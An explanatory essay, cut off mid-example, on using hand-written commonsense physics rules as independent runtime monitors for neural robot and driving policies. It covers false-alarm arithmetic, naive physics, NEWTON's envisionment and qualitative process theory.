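# Commonsense plausibility checkers as independent monitors for learned policies

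## What a plausibility checker does and how to judge one

A commonsense plausibility checker is a program that runs beside a neural network and compares its outputs with general knowledge of the world: heavy objects stay where they are unless something pushes them, a dropped cup falls, drivers stop at red lights. Programmers write this knowledge in symbolic form, as explicit facts and rules that a person can read and a program can reason with. The checker flags any output that conflicts with the rules. The rules come from research that began in the 1970s, when AI researchers first tried to express everyday physics in logic. Using them to check neural networks is much more recent.

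In the MIT doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) describes a self-driving car whose vision system reports a mailbox crossing the street. Mailboxes do not move by themselves, so any person reading the report would notice that it is almost certainly wrong. The network may well have no step that could reveal the error, because it turns camera pixels into labels and does not have to compare those labels with what mailboxes are like. Gilpin wrote a program that makes this comparison.

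The network in this example is a learned policy, a neural network that has learned, from data or by trial and error, to map what a system senses to what it does. The term here also covers networks that only produce labels for other parts of the system to act on. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list the familiar weaknesses of such networks in robots: people cannot easily interpret them, they do poorly in situations unlike their training, and an attacker can craft inputs that mislead them. A checker is added in the hope of catching some of the resulting errors before they do damage, but it does not fix the weaknesses themselves.

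What happens after a flag depends on the machine. The system can halt the policy so that a person can step in, as Manganaris and colleagues describe. It can also switch to a simpler behavior, such as slowing down while the camera takes another frame, or keep running and ask a person. Each response has drawbacks, and stopping can itself be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. It also warns that people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and losses of balance, and that handing over control achieves little when the operator lacks the information or the time to use it.

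### Plausible, correct and safe

Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, defines reasonableness as obedience to a set of commonsense rules. In practice, an output counts as plausible when it breaks none of the rules someone has written, which is a much weaker property than correctness. If a network captions an image of an empty street "a woman crossing the street", the caption is wrong but breaks no rule of everyday physics. Gilpin's thesis acknowledges this problem in real image-captioning systems, whose wrong captions often describe possible scenes other than the one in the picture. Testing a caption against its image is much harder than testing it against rules, because it requires something like a second vision system.

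A physically plausible action can still be unsafe, such as a car accelerating towards a person on a crossing. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the milder example of a robot that grasps the wrong cup. The survey uses it to show the limits of monitors that watch only sensor data and system health, but a checker of everyday physics would also miss the error, because picking up any cup is an ordinary event. To catch errors like these, the rule writer has to add rules about purposes and harms. Gilpin did this for vehicle plans by taking rules from a driving handbook.

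True reports can also be implausible. A mailbox can cross the street, for example, if it is on the back of a truck. A flag is therefore evidence, but not proof, of an error, and the absence of a flag is rather weak evidence that the output was right.

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. Manganaris and colleagues sort the monitors for robot policies into two groups. Monitors with explicit specifications test the robot's behaviour against logical formulas, for instance that the arm always stays below a given speed. Monitors with implicit specifications detect signs of trouble without a formal statement of correct behaviour, such as a state unlike the robot's training data or a high score from a second network trained on past failures. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already made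 much the same distinction, and it included the implicit group because specifications for camera-based perception are very hard to write from first principles. Labelled data takes the place of the specification, so a monitor can only check whether new inputs have drifted away from that data.

A plausibility checker is a kind of explicit monitor. Most specifications describe one task on one machine, but a plausibility rule applies across tasks and states only a necessary condition for a correct output. One such rule, another of Gilpin's examples, is that elephants do not appear in the sky, so a network that reports one there has very probably made a mistake. Rules like this can catch some perception errors even though nobody can write down everything that makes the detection of a pedestrian correct. They still miss most wrong detections.

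### Where a check can sit

A checker can test the scene as the policy perceives it, the action that the policy proposes, or the result after the action.

In the mailbox example, the checker examines the perceived scene. It receives a description of objects and what they are doing, and can catch an error before it influences any decision. But many perceptual errors have no consequences. A wrong label on a distant bird may break a rule as clearly as a wrong label on a cyclist, and the checker cannot rank the two errors unless its rules also cover what the car is about to do.

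A check on a proposed action has to consider the action together with the state of the world. If the policy proposes to drive on while a pedestrian is in the car's path, the combination breaks a rule, though neither fact does so alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that the same command can have quite different physical consequences depending on that state. The checker therefore needs a description of the scene, and the most readily available source is usually the policy's own perception. If the network has missed the pedestrian, "drive on" will pass any rule that relies on that network's list of objects.

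After an action, the checker can compare the result with what should have happened. When a gripper has closed and lifted, the cup should be off the table. If it is still there, the attempt failed, regardless of the policy's internal state. Work on automated planning has long used checks around actions. Gilpin describes action monitoring, which verifies an action's preconditions immediately before the action, and causal-link monitoring, which tests the conditions that connect one step of a plan to the next. Checks on results have the most direct evidence, but because they come after the action, they help when a robot can retry a failed lift and not when a car has already pulled out in front of a truck.

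### What independence means

One argument for a separate checker is that it reduces the number of undetected errors. If a policy errs once in 10,000 decisions and the checker misses one error in ten, an error gets past both only once in 100,000 decisions. This calculation holds only if the checker misses one in ten of the errors that this policy actually makes. If the developer measured the miss rate on randomly inserted errors, the policy's own errors may be concentrated among those the checker misses, and in the worst case the checker catches none of them. A checker is independent to the degree that its errors are unrelated to the policy's errors.

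A checker can be independent of the policy in several ways. It may use different knowledge, such as written facts about mailboxes where the policy network has pixel statistics. It may read different sensors, such as a laser range-finder instead of the camera. It may have been built by different people who did not share the first team's assumptions. It may also have no training in common with the policy, neither data nor a pretrained network. Independence in one of these ways does not guarantee independence in the others, and shared dependencies can be easy to miss. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that sensors of quite different types may share a clock, a calibration procedure, a processor or a power supply.

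A hand-written commonsense checker is largely independent of the policy in its knowledge and training, but its sensor input is often not independent. In the mailbox case, the checker receives the words "mailbox", "crossing" and "street" from the network and never receives the image. If the network had labelled a real pedestrian as a lamp post, the description would have contained a lamp post beside a road, and the checker would have had nothing to flag. Such shared errors are the most serious threat to using a checker as an independent monitor.

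Such a checker is also independent in that it needs no access to the network's internals. Gilpin wanted this because fault-finding methods normally require knowledge of the mechanism, and a neural network's mechanism may be impossible to interpret or its owner may keep it secret. A checker that uses only the network's outputs works in both cases, and it can stay in place when the manufacturer retrains the network, as long as the output format does not change.

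A plausibility checker that sees only a policy's outputs discards the information in its internal activity. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead trained monitors on that internal activity. On a physical robot working at a stove, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically about two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The sample is small, but a checker that can respond only after an implausible output has no equivalent early warning.

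### Five terms for judging a checker

A false alarm is a flag on an acceptable output, and a miss is a faulty output that the checker lets through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines these statistically as the probability of an alarm given that the monitored sequence was safe and the probability of no alarm given that it was unsafe. Under that definition, an alarm at any step of a safe sequence counts as a false alarm. This matters when comparing published figures, because the same checker can look excellent or mediocre depending on whether false alarms are counted per decision or per sequence. A checker with a false alarm rate of 0.01% per decision has about a 9.5% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 1,000 decisions, if the alarms are independent.

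A checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate need to be judged together. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the limiting case of a monitor so strict that it raises a warning on every input, which makes the network safe but of no practical use. Monitors that produce a numerical score have a threshold that an engineer can adjust to trade misses for false alarms. A checker with yes-or-no rules has no threshold, so its builders can shift the balance only by adding, deleting or rewriting rules.

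Coverage is the share of situations to which the checker's knowledge applies. If no rule mentions scooters, the checker can't really judge a scooter. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) treat an inconclusive verdict as a normal outcome of monitoring, because a monitor observes only part of a system and only its history so far. But a plausibility checker in a moving car still has to pass or flag the cases it can't judge. Gaps in coverage become misses if the designer lets these cases pass, and false alarms if the designer flags them.

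A checker is brittle if it gives wrong verdicts on small or ordinary variations that the rule writers did not foresee. In the 2018 talk *Software Governance and Automobiles*, Gilpin showed an early version of the checker rejecting the sentence "a penguin eats food". The knowledge base placed penguins in Antarctica and food in the refrigerator, and a rule required the eater and the food to be in the same place. This differs from low coverage because the checker had facts about both penguins and food but drew a wrong conclusion from them.

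Grounding turns sensor readings or network outputs into the symbols that the checker reasons about. The rule "do not drive on if a pedestrian is in the path" is easy to write, but somebody has to decide how many centimetres from the kerb counts as "in the path", and a program has to estimate that distance from noisy data. A checker with sound rules can give a wrong verdict because of a grounding error, so a test on neatly typed sentences reveals little about performance on a road.

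### Why rare errors make false alarms expensive

Suppose a policy errs once in 10,000 decisions, and a checker catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 2% of the good decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the checker catches 0.9 errors on average and wrongly flags about 200 of the 9,999 good decisions. It therefore raises roughly 222 false alarms for every error it catches.

In general, if *p* is the policy's error rate, *d* the share of errors caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms per true alarm is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*). With *p* at one in 10,000 and *d* at 90%, the false alarm rate has the following effect:

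| False alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 decisions | False alarms per true alarm | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 222 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.1 | 47% |

Even if a checker flags only 0.01% of good decisions, slightly more than half of its flags are false. Catching more errors hardly helps. A checker that caught every error but still flagged 2% of good decisions would raise 200 false alarms per true one instead of 222. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about programs that detect break-ins on computer networks, where attacks are also rare compared with innocent events. It concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector.

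The calculation also shows how a test can make a checker look better than it would in use. Gilpin's test set for scene descriptions held 50 reasonable and 50 unreasonable sentences. On a set with that balance, the checker with 90% detection and 2% false alarms would produce 45 true alarms and one false alarm, because half the cases are errors. A test of that size also can't establish a false alarm rate as low as 0.01%. If a checker raises no false alarms on 50 good cases, its true false alarm rate could still be close to 6% at the 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of 0.01% takes about 30,000 good decisions in a row without a false alarm.

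The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. With 222 false alarms for every real error flagged, acting on flags is worthwhile only if averting one error does more good than 222 needless interventions do harm. That may be true if the intervention is a second look at the same camera frame, but it is plainly not true of hard braking on a motorway. A car that made ten decisions a second with a 2% false alarm rate would brake needlessly every five seconds on average.

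*RESCUE* (2026) calculated break-even false alarm rates for learned monitors on robot policies in a suite of simulated tasks, where each alarm made the robot stop and start again. Above the break-even rate, alarms waste more effort than they save. With a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false alarm rate was 7.25% and the break-even rate was 1.01%. With a second policy, π0.5, the monitor caught 52% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 7.04% and a break-even rate of 0.45%. Even with flawless detection, the break-even rate would have been only about 3% for the first policy and a little over 2% for the second. Timing was part of the problem, because a correct alarm saves less effort the later it comes, and with OpenVLA-OFT correct alarms came on average at step 133 of an attempt.

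## Writing everyday physics in logic and listing every possible outcome

A plausibility checker needs rules about the everyday world, and two research projects of the 1970s supplied them in very different ways. Patrick Hayes, a British computer scientist, wanted to write down in logic a large part of what ordinary adults know about physical things. Johan de Kleer, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program that listed everything that could happen in one small area of mechanics. Nobody has completed Hayes's plan. De Kleer's program covered very little, but because it listed every possible outcome, anything missing from the list could be ruled out as impossible.

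### Hayes and naive physics

Hayes argued for writing everyday physics in logic in *The Naive Physics Manifesto*, written in 1978. By naive physics he meant what people use to carry a full cup across a room, as opposed to the physics they learn at school. *The qualitative representation of physical systems* (Coiera, 1992) lists objects, shape, movement, substances and time among the topics the formalism was meant to cover. The classic example is a fluid, whose behaviour people can predict without knowing fluid dynamics.

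AI programs of that period mostly reasoned about toy worlds, such as a table with a few blocks on it. Hayes objected that a toy theory has too few axioms to fix what its symbols mean. Suppose a theory has a relation *On* and two axioms: nothing is on itself, and if A is on B then B is not on A. Both axioms remain true if *On* means "is older than". To exclude that reading, the writer has to add that a thing resting on another falls when the support is removed, moves when the support moves, and so on. Hayes therefore wanted many axioms for each concept, all in one framework. A checker with too few axioms passes reports that conflict with its author's intended meaning, because none of the axioms rules them out.

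Hayes divided the work into clusters, which are groups of concepts with many axioms connecting them to one another and few connecting them to anything else. Insides, outsides, lids and leaks, for example, belong in one cluster because it is hard to state a fact about one without mentioning another. A researcher could work out one cluster in depth and join it to the others later.

Hayes also changed how the logic dealt with time. Earlier theories of action, including one he had developed with the AI pioneer John McCarthy in 1969, described the world as a series of snapshots, each covering everything at one instant. An action turned one snapshot into the next, and the axioms had to state everything the action left unchanged. Hayes replaced the snapshots with histories, which are bounded pieces of space and time in which something happens. The stream of tea from a pot, for example, begins when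 the pot tips, ends with the last drop and fills the space between spout and cup. Two histories can affect each other only where they meet, so a program reasoning about the tea can ignore a door closing upstairs. That would suit a checker, which has to judge one part of a scene without a description of the rest of the world. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy objected that histories, which he called "space time tubes", were an unnecessary burden on most everyday reasoning about physical things.

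### A rule about liquids

Hayes worked out the cluster for liquids in some detail. Liquids are hard to describe in logic because they have no lasting shape and because people identify them in two ways. Forbus (1996), in *Qualitative Reasoning*, gives the example of a river, which people treat as one lasting thing although its water is always changing. To understand a refrigerator, an engineer instead follows a particular piece of fluid around the circuit. The choice affects which reports a checker should reject. If a vision network reports more tea in a cup than there was a second ago, the report is plausible when "the tea" means whatever the cup holds, but impossible when it means one particular piece of liquid, which cannot grow.

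A rule about leaving a container shows what an axiom in such a theory looks like. In words: if a piece of liquid is wholly inside a container at one time and not wholly inside it at a later time, then in between some of it went through an opening. In symbols, with *p* for the piece, *c* for the container, *o* for an opening and *t* for times:

∀p, c, t₁, t₂ : Liquid(p) ∧ Container(c) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ In(p, c, t₁) ∧ ¬In(p, c, t₂) → ∃o, t : Opening(o, c) ∧ t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂ ∧ Crosses(p, o, t)

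The sign ∀ means "for all", ∃ "there is", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and → "implies". A sealed bottle has no opening, so the right-hand side is false for it, and the liquid must still be inside. If a network's output describes a bottle as sealed and full, and later as sealed and empty, the checker can derive a contradiction and raise a flag.

The rule fails for a cardboard carton, because milk can soak through the wall. The writer can restrict the rule to watertight containers, but then the checker needs to know which ones are watertight, and a camera may not show that. Motion makes the rules even harder to write. In a 2013 mailing-list message, *Re: Question about ontology*, Hayes treated the column of liquid entering a bottle as a piece of space in its own right. He wrote that all of the geometry can be put into axioms, "but it does get rather complicated".

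Hayes wanted a theory of what people believe about physics, but a monitor needs axioms that hold for the machine's actual surroundings. The two differ in exactly the cases that surprise people. For example, liquid does not run uphill according to everyday intuition, but a checker with that rule would flag a working siphon.

### NEWTON and the sliding block

In *Multiple Representations of Knowledge in a Mechanics Problem-Solver*, de Kleer (1977) observed that many problem-solving programs of the time could solve problems that people find difficult but not easier versions of the same problems. People do not set up an equation to decide whether a marble released inside a bowl will reach the bottom. De Kleer's program NEWTON tried qualitative reasoning first and used equations only when that did not produce an answer.

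The easy way was envisionment, which means generating every outcome that the rough features of a situation allow. Take a small block on a frictionless track shaped like a valley. Both ends of the track are open, and the block starts at rest partway up the left slope, below the left end. A qualitative state records only which part of the track the block is on and which way it is moving:

| State | The block is | Possible next states |
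|---|---|---|
| 1 | at rest on the left slope | 2 |
| 2 | moving down the left slope | 3 |
| 3 | at the bottom, moving right | 4 |
| 4 | moving up the right slope | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | off the right end | none |
| 6 | at rest on the right slope | 7 |
| 7 | moving down the right slope | 8 |
| 8 | at the bottom, moving left | 9 |
| 9 | moving up the left slope | 1 or 10 |
| 10 | off the left end | none |

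The graph has ten states and ten transitions. It branches at states 4 and 9, where the block is climbing, because slopes and directions alone don't determine whether it will run out of speed before it runs out of track. (The table leaves out the case of a block that stops exactly at an end.)

The list of states is enough to answer some questions. For example, the block can never come to rest and stay at the bottom, because the list has no such state. Whether the block falls off the right end depends on heights. If it starts at height *h* above the bottom and the right end is at height *r*, conservation of energy gives its speed *v* at the end as *v*² = 2*g*(*h* − *r*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A block that starts at 2 metres reaches an end at 1.5 metres with a speed of about 3.1 metres per second and flies off. With the end at 2.5 metres, *v*² would be negative, so the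 block turns back before reaching it. Conservation of energy also rules out state 10, because without friction the block climbs back to its starting height and no further.

Comparing two heights is enough for this track but not for a loop-the-loop. A block stays on the track at the top of a loop of radius *a* only if *v*² is at least *ga*, so it must start at a height of at least 2.5*a*. A block released at 2.2*a* starts above the top of the loop, which is at 2*a*, but still falls off, so comparing the two heights does not predict the fall. NEWTON's three problems were the loop, the sliding block and an object sliding off a dome. Bundy (1978), in *Will it Reach the Top?*, adapted another mechanics program to the same three and complained that some of NEWTON's reasoning steps were irrelevant to the answer.

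Truxaw (1987), in *Computational models of physics problem solving*, works through NEWTON's output for a slightly more complicated track, which lists five possible courses of events. Two end with the block oscillating and three with it falling off one end. NEWTON stored these as a tree, in which a state never recurs because each visit happens at a different time. A graph like the one above suits a monitor better, since a block that oscillates for an hour cycles through the same eight states.

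### Machines built from parts

NEWTON's method covered only objects on tracks, and Truxaw notes that de Kleer thought its envisioner too weak for more complex problems. In 1984 de Kleer and his colleague John Seely Brown published a more general method that builds the description of a machine from descriptions of its components. The components affect one another only through fixed connection points, such as terminals or pipe ends. Each component has its own equations, which can change while the machine runs, for instance when a valve shuts.

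The equations are called confluences. They keep only the direction in which each quantity is changing: up (+), steady (0) or down (−). An adjustable resistor makes a simple example. Ohm's law, which Forbus also uses to explain confluences, states that the voltage *V* across the resistor equals the current *I* times the resistance *R*. For small changes, d*V* = *R* d*I* + *I* d*R*. As long as *I* and *R* are positive, only the signs of the changes matter, and the law becomes

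∂V = ∂I + ∂R

where ∂ stands for the direction of change. Two plus signs add up to a plus, and a plus and a zero also make a plus. A plus and a minus can make anything, because the signs don't reveal which change is larger.

Suppose a battery holds the voltage steady while someone turns up the resistance. Then ∂V is 0, ∂R is + and ∂I has to be −. If the ammeter shows a rising current, then a sensor is faulty, the battery is not holding the voltage steady, or the resistor is not obeying Ohm's law. The three quantities can change in 27 combinations, and the confluence excludes 14 of them and allows 13, even though it contains no numbers. But if voltage and resistance both rise, the current may rise, fall or stay the same, so a checker with only this confluence will accept any current reading.

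De Kleer and Brown added the principle of "no function in structure", under which the model of a part must not assume that the whole machine works. A switch model in which current flows whenever the switch is closed breaks this principle, because no current flows if the battery is flat. The principle is particularly useful for monitoring, where the machine may well be broken.

Ambiguity of this kind can be useful. Forbus gives the example of a car that is slowing down as it heads towards a robot. Qualitative reasoning yields two possible futures, one with a collision and one without, which shows that the car's deceleration should be measured. Ambiguity is a more serious problem in long chains of reasoning. In *Qualitative reasoning overtime*, Trave-Massuyes (1992) reported after about a decade of experience that purely qualitative descriptions were often insufficient, because the imprecision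 spreads as the reasoning goes on. This spreading imprecision causes a checker to miss problems it should flag.

### Using the graph as a check

A program can use an envisionment to check plausibility by translating each observation into one of the graph's states and looking for an arrow from the previous state to the new one. If there is none, the program flags the transition as impossible. *Qualitative Reasoning About Space and Motion* (Forbus, 1983) used envisioning in roughly this way to test an object's actual motion against assumptions about it.

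Suppose a vision network reports the block moving down the right slope, then reports it moving up the same slope. The table has no arrow from state 7 to state 4, so the checker raises a flag. The ten states form 90 ordered pairs of different states, and the checker would flag 80 of them. The same lookup works on plans. If a robot's policy proposes to release the block and collect it once it comes to rest at the bottom, the plan relies on a state that is not in the graph.

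On a real track, however, the plan would work, because friction eventually brings the block to rest at the bottom. Truxaw remarks that commonsense reasoning about a more realistic situation would produce a different envisionment. The guarantee that nothing outside the graph can happen holds only where the graph's idealised assumptions hold. A child who pushes the block back up the slope would also set off a false alarm. A modeller can add friction and pushing, but each addition allows more transitions, so the checker catches fewer errors.

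The allowed transitions also depend on the timing of the observations. States 1, 3, 6 and 8 each last only an instant, so a camera will almost never record them, and a checker that required them to be observed would constantly raise false alarms. The checker therefore has to allow the block to pass through them unseen. Six states remain, and six of their 30 ordered pairs are allowed. If the camera is so slow that the block can swing across the valley and back between two frames, every state on the track becomes reachable from every other. The checker can then flag only a block that has fallen off and reappears on the track.

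Even a perfect graph for this track does not apply to a cup on a table. Somebody has to write a model for each kind of situation the monitored system will meet, which raises Hayes's question again of how much everyday physics people can write down.

### The dispute over coverage

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had been a prominent supporter of the logicist programme, which aimed to write commonsense knowledge in logic before building programs that use it. He gave it up in "A Critique of Pure Reason", published in 1987 with replies. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned note among McCarthy's computer files, quotes his central complaint that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". A deduction is an inference whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. Concluding from an empty soda cup that somebody drank the soda is not a deduction,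 since the soda may have been poured down the sink. If most everyday reasoning is like this, working out what follows from a set of axioms reveals little about what a sensible reasoner would conclude. McDermott inferred that researchers could not write the knowledge first and build the program later.

Replying in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) agreed with McDermott that most reasoning is not deductive but found him too pessimistic about the consequences. He thought researchers could still write knowledge down before programming, as long as they also wrote down preferences and plans. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had understated the problems with logic. McCarthy, in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, defended the programme but conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of its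 use. He argued that deduction operates within a model of the situation, and that other kinds of reasoning are needed to decide whether the model fits the world.

McCarthy's division of labour fits a plausibility checker rather well. The checker has to deduce that a report contradicts the rules, but it doesn't have to work out why the cup is empty. McDermott's main complaint is therefore a weaker objection to a checker than to a program that is supposed to think for itself. The remaining difficulty is fitting the model to the world, which for a monitor means grounding.

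Checkers need one kind of reasoning that goes beyond ordinary deduction, because most everyday rules have exceptions. A mailbox stays put by default, but a program should withdraw that conclusion when it learns that the mailbox is on a truck. Logics that allow this are called non-monotonic, and a puzzle about a man called Fred had exposed a flaw in them. Someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots Fred. Guns normally stay loaded and people normally stay alive, but the two defaults conflict here, and the logics of the day gave no reason to prefer the first. They allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so that Fred survived. A checker that used such a logic could not have flagged a report that Fred was alive. McCarthy replied that his group had since found two formalisms that solved the problem, and predicted that McDermott could find new ones if he worked at it.

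The largest attempt at coverage was Cyc, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to collect most of the commonsense knowledge people use in daily life. According to Coiera, Lenat's team believed that rule-based programs were brittle partly because they had no general knowledge to fall back on. With such knowledge, a checker with no rule about scooters could use its rules about vehicles or, failing those, its rules about solid objects. Lenat and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum also accepted that collecting millions of rules would not be enough without general methods for applying them. Gilpin's checker, for example, did not lack facts when it rejected the sentence about the penguin. Cyc's builders wrote millions of assertions over decades, but it never became the shared foundation for other AI programs that Lenat had hoped for.

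Most other researchers worked on a much smaller scale. Coiera reports that by 1992 most work had moved from everyday physics to the physics of complex devices, where a model has clear boundaries and an engineer will pay for it. Those who stayed with everyday physics typically took one problem at a time. Shanahan, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, formalised the cracking of an egg and asked how a robot might connect the symbols to the world. The computer scientist Ernest Davis devoted a whole paper, *Pouring Liquids* (2010), to proving that liquid can be poured from one container into another. The proof is a strict deduction from only qualitative information about the containers' shapes and motions, and it applies to solid objects that move slowly.

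These are real successes, and they show how much work this approach takes. Miller and Morgenstern, in *Common Sense Problem Page*, a collection of challenge problems for the field, call formalising the knowledge for even simple problems "a huge undertaking". Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, looks back on a detailed symbolic model of reasoning about containers that he helped develop. Fifty years after Hayes's proposal, this work is still fairly close to where Hayes began with liquids. Marcus calls the solution "hardly elegant" and the problem one small facet of a very large challenge.

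Many AI researchers have concluded that commonsense is easier to learn from data than to formalise. The main evidence is that language models answer a wide range of questions about cups, lids and spills without being given axioms about them. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes the knowledge-based AI of the 1980s as well-founded but inefficient, and the data-driven AI that followed as efficient but unsound.

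The sceptics were largely right about coverage, and a checker that handles every household object will probably have to be trained. But soundness matters more in a monitor than in most other programs, and a monitor for one machine needs far less than all of everyday physics. Someone building a robot that fills bottles could write the axioms about containers and leave out eggs, penguins and scooters. If the checker flags a bottle, the engineer can trace the flag to the axiom about openings and the reports that the bottle was sealed, full and then empty. At least one of these must be wrong. A learned judge that only scores the scene as unlikely does not give the engineer this short list of possible errors to check.

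## Qualitative process theory as a test of what can happen

Hayes's axioms for liquids were hard to use when two things happened at once, as when someone pours water into a leaky can. One rule covers filling and another covers leaking, but neither determines what happens to the water level. Kenneth Forbus, then a doctoral student at MIT, ran into this problem while trying to turn the axioms into a program. His *Qualitative Process Theory* (1984) describes each process separately and gives a general method for combining their effects.

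In *Qualitative process theory*, a retrospective written twelve years after the first paper, Forbus (1993) recalls that his work on STEAMER also shaped the theory. STEAMER was a training project for the US Navy that aimed to produce tutoring software for operators of steam propulsion plants. Using de Kleer's methods, Forbus built a successful demonstration about one valve in two weeks, then spent two months on other parts of the plant and mostly failed. One reason was that de Kleer's signs were too weak. They could show that the water in a kettle heats up, but not that it will boil, because that requires comparing its temperature with the boiling point.

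The theory gives a checker a list of everything that could be changing a quantity. If a report describes a change that nothing on the list could cause, either the report or the list is wrong. Forbus called this use of the theory "skeptical analysis" and gave the example of examining a proposed perpetual motion machine.

### Quantities, views and processes

A quantity, such as the temperature of the water in a pan, has an amount and a derivative, the rate at which the amount is changing. The theory does not use numerical values for either. It places the amount in a quantity space, an ordered set of the values that matter, such as the freezing point, the boiling point and the temperature of the burner. The order can be incomplete. For example, it may place the water's temperature below both the boiling point and the burner's temperature without specifying which of those two is higher.

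Forbus chose these comparison points because processes start and stop at them. Suppose a program knows only that the water is between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. Widening the range to 85 degrees doesn't change what can be happening in the pan, but widening it to 220 degrees does, because the water could then be boiling.

The theory uses individual views to describe objects that exist only part of the time. The view for a contained liquid applies to a container and a substance. Its precondition is that the container can hold the substance, and its quantity condition is that the amount inside is above zero. While both conditions are met, the program treats the liquid as an object whose level depends on its amount. When the amount reaches zero, the program stops treating the liquid as an existing object.

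The difference between the two kinds of condition matters later for monitoring. Quantity conditions compare quantities, so the theory can predict when they will change. Preconditions cover everything else, such as whether somebody has closed a valve, which no theory of physics can predict.

A process has the same parts as a view, plus a list of influences. Heat flow looks like this:

| Part | Heat flow |
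|---|---|
| Individuals | a source, a destination and a path between them |
| Preconditions | heat can pass along the path |
| Quantity conditions | the source is hotter than the destination |
| Relations | the flow rate is above zero and increases with the temperature difference |
| Influences | I−(heat of source, flow rate) and I+(heat of destination, flow rate) |

I+ and I− are direct influences. I+ means that the flow rate adds to the destination's heat, and I− means that it subtracts from the source's heat. Direct influences on the same quantity add up. If a burner supplies heat to a pan at rate *b* and the pan loses heat to the air at rate *a*, the heat in the pan changes at rate *b* − *a*.

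Other quantities change only as a consequence, and the theory links them with qualitative proportionalities. For example, level ∝Q+ amount means that the level of a liquid increases with its amount if nothing else changes, while ∝Q− means that one quantity decreases as the other increases. This is very weak information, since it is true whether the level equals the amount, the square of the amount, or the amount multiplied by the temperature. The proportionality also has a causal direction, because adding water raises the level and not the other way around. The theory does not allow a quantity to be influenced both directly and indirectly at the same time.

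The central assumption is that only processes cause change, either directly or through a chain of proportionalities. Forbus called this the sole mechanism assumption. It follows that a quantity stays constant if no active process affects it.

The theory determines the form of these descriptions but not their content. The same notation can express Newton's laws of motion, the older belief that a push gives an object an "impetus" that gradually wears off, or a kind of heat flow that violates the conservation of energy. A checker built on the theory will therefore enforce incorrect physics as strictly as correct physics.

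### A container of water on a burner

Forbus's main example is a can partly filled with water over a flame. The lid is open at first, but it closes and seals as soon as the water boils. The can is rigid and bursts if the pressure inside reaches a certain value. To keep the example simple, Forbus assumes that the flame's temperature stays constant and the can loses no heat to the air.

The first step is to find the active processes. The burner is hotter than the water and heat can pass between them, so heat flow is active. Boiling is not active yet because the water has not reached its boiling point.

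The next step, resolving the influences, determines which way each quantity is changing. The only direct influence on the water's heat is positive, so the heat increases. Temperature is qualitatively proportional to heat, so it rises too. The amount of water stays the same because no active process affects it.

Limit analysis then finds what can happen next. For each changing quantity, the program checks whether the quantity can reach the nearest values in its quantity space. The boiling point and the burner's temperature are both above the water's temperature. If the water reaches the burner's temperature first, heat stops flowing and nothing more happens. If it reaches the boiling point first, boiling begins. The program has to keep both possibilities unless the quantity space places the burner's temperature above the boiling point.

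Once the water boils, the lid seals and the three steps start again. Boiling removes heat from the water as fast as the burner supplies it. It also has a negative influence on the amount of water and a positive influence on the amount of steam. The pressure is harder to work out because it increases with the amount and heat of the steam but decreases with the steam's volume, and all three are growing. The volume grows because the steam spreads into the space that the water leaves.

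The signs alone therefore don't show whether the pressure rises. Forbus settled the question with one more fact about steam, which is that it needs far more room than the water it came from. A rigid, sealed can gives the steam only the room that the water has vacated, so the pressure has to rise. Limit analysis can now include the possibility that the pressure reaches the bursting point:

| Situation | Active processes | What can happen next |
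|---|---|---|
| Water warming | heat flow | the water reaches the burner's temperature and everything stops, or boiling begins |
| Water boiling | heat flow, boiling | the water runs out, boiling pauses, the water reaches the burner's temperature and everything stops, or the can bursts |
| Only steam left | heat flow | the steam reaches the burner's temperature and everything stops, or the can bursts |

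As pressure rises in a real can, the water boils at an ever higher temperature, but the graph of states shows boiling repeatedly stopping and starting. This happens because higher pressure raises the boiling point. If the boiling point rises faster than the water's temperature, the graph has boiling stop until the water heats up a little more. Forbus called such false cycles "stutter" and gave a rule for recognising them. A real oscillation, such as a block bouncing on a spring, includes changes that continue for some time, whereas the changes in stutter last only an instant. Without this rule, a checker might predict that camera footage will show the boiling stop.

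The derivation needs no figures for temperature, pressure or the strength of the metal to show that the can may explode. Whether this particular can will explode depends on those figures. A checker can still accept a report that a sealed can on a burner has burst. It should flag the same report about an open can, because in this model only a closed container can explode.

### Checking a household robot

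In a constructed example, a household robot watches a pan of water on a lit burner, and its policy network reports that the water is getting cooler. The checker's only processes are heat flow from the burner, boiling, and liquid flowing in or out. The burner is hotter than the water, the water is below its boiling point, and no liquid is entering or leaving the pan.

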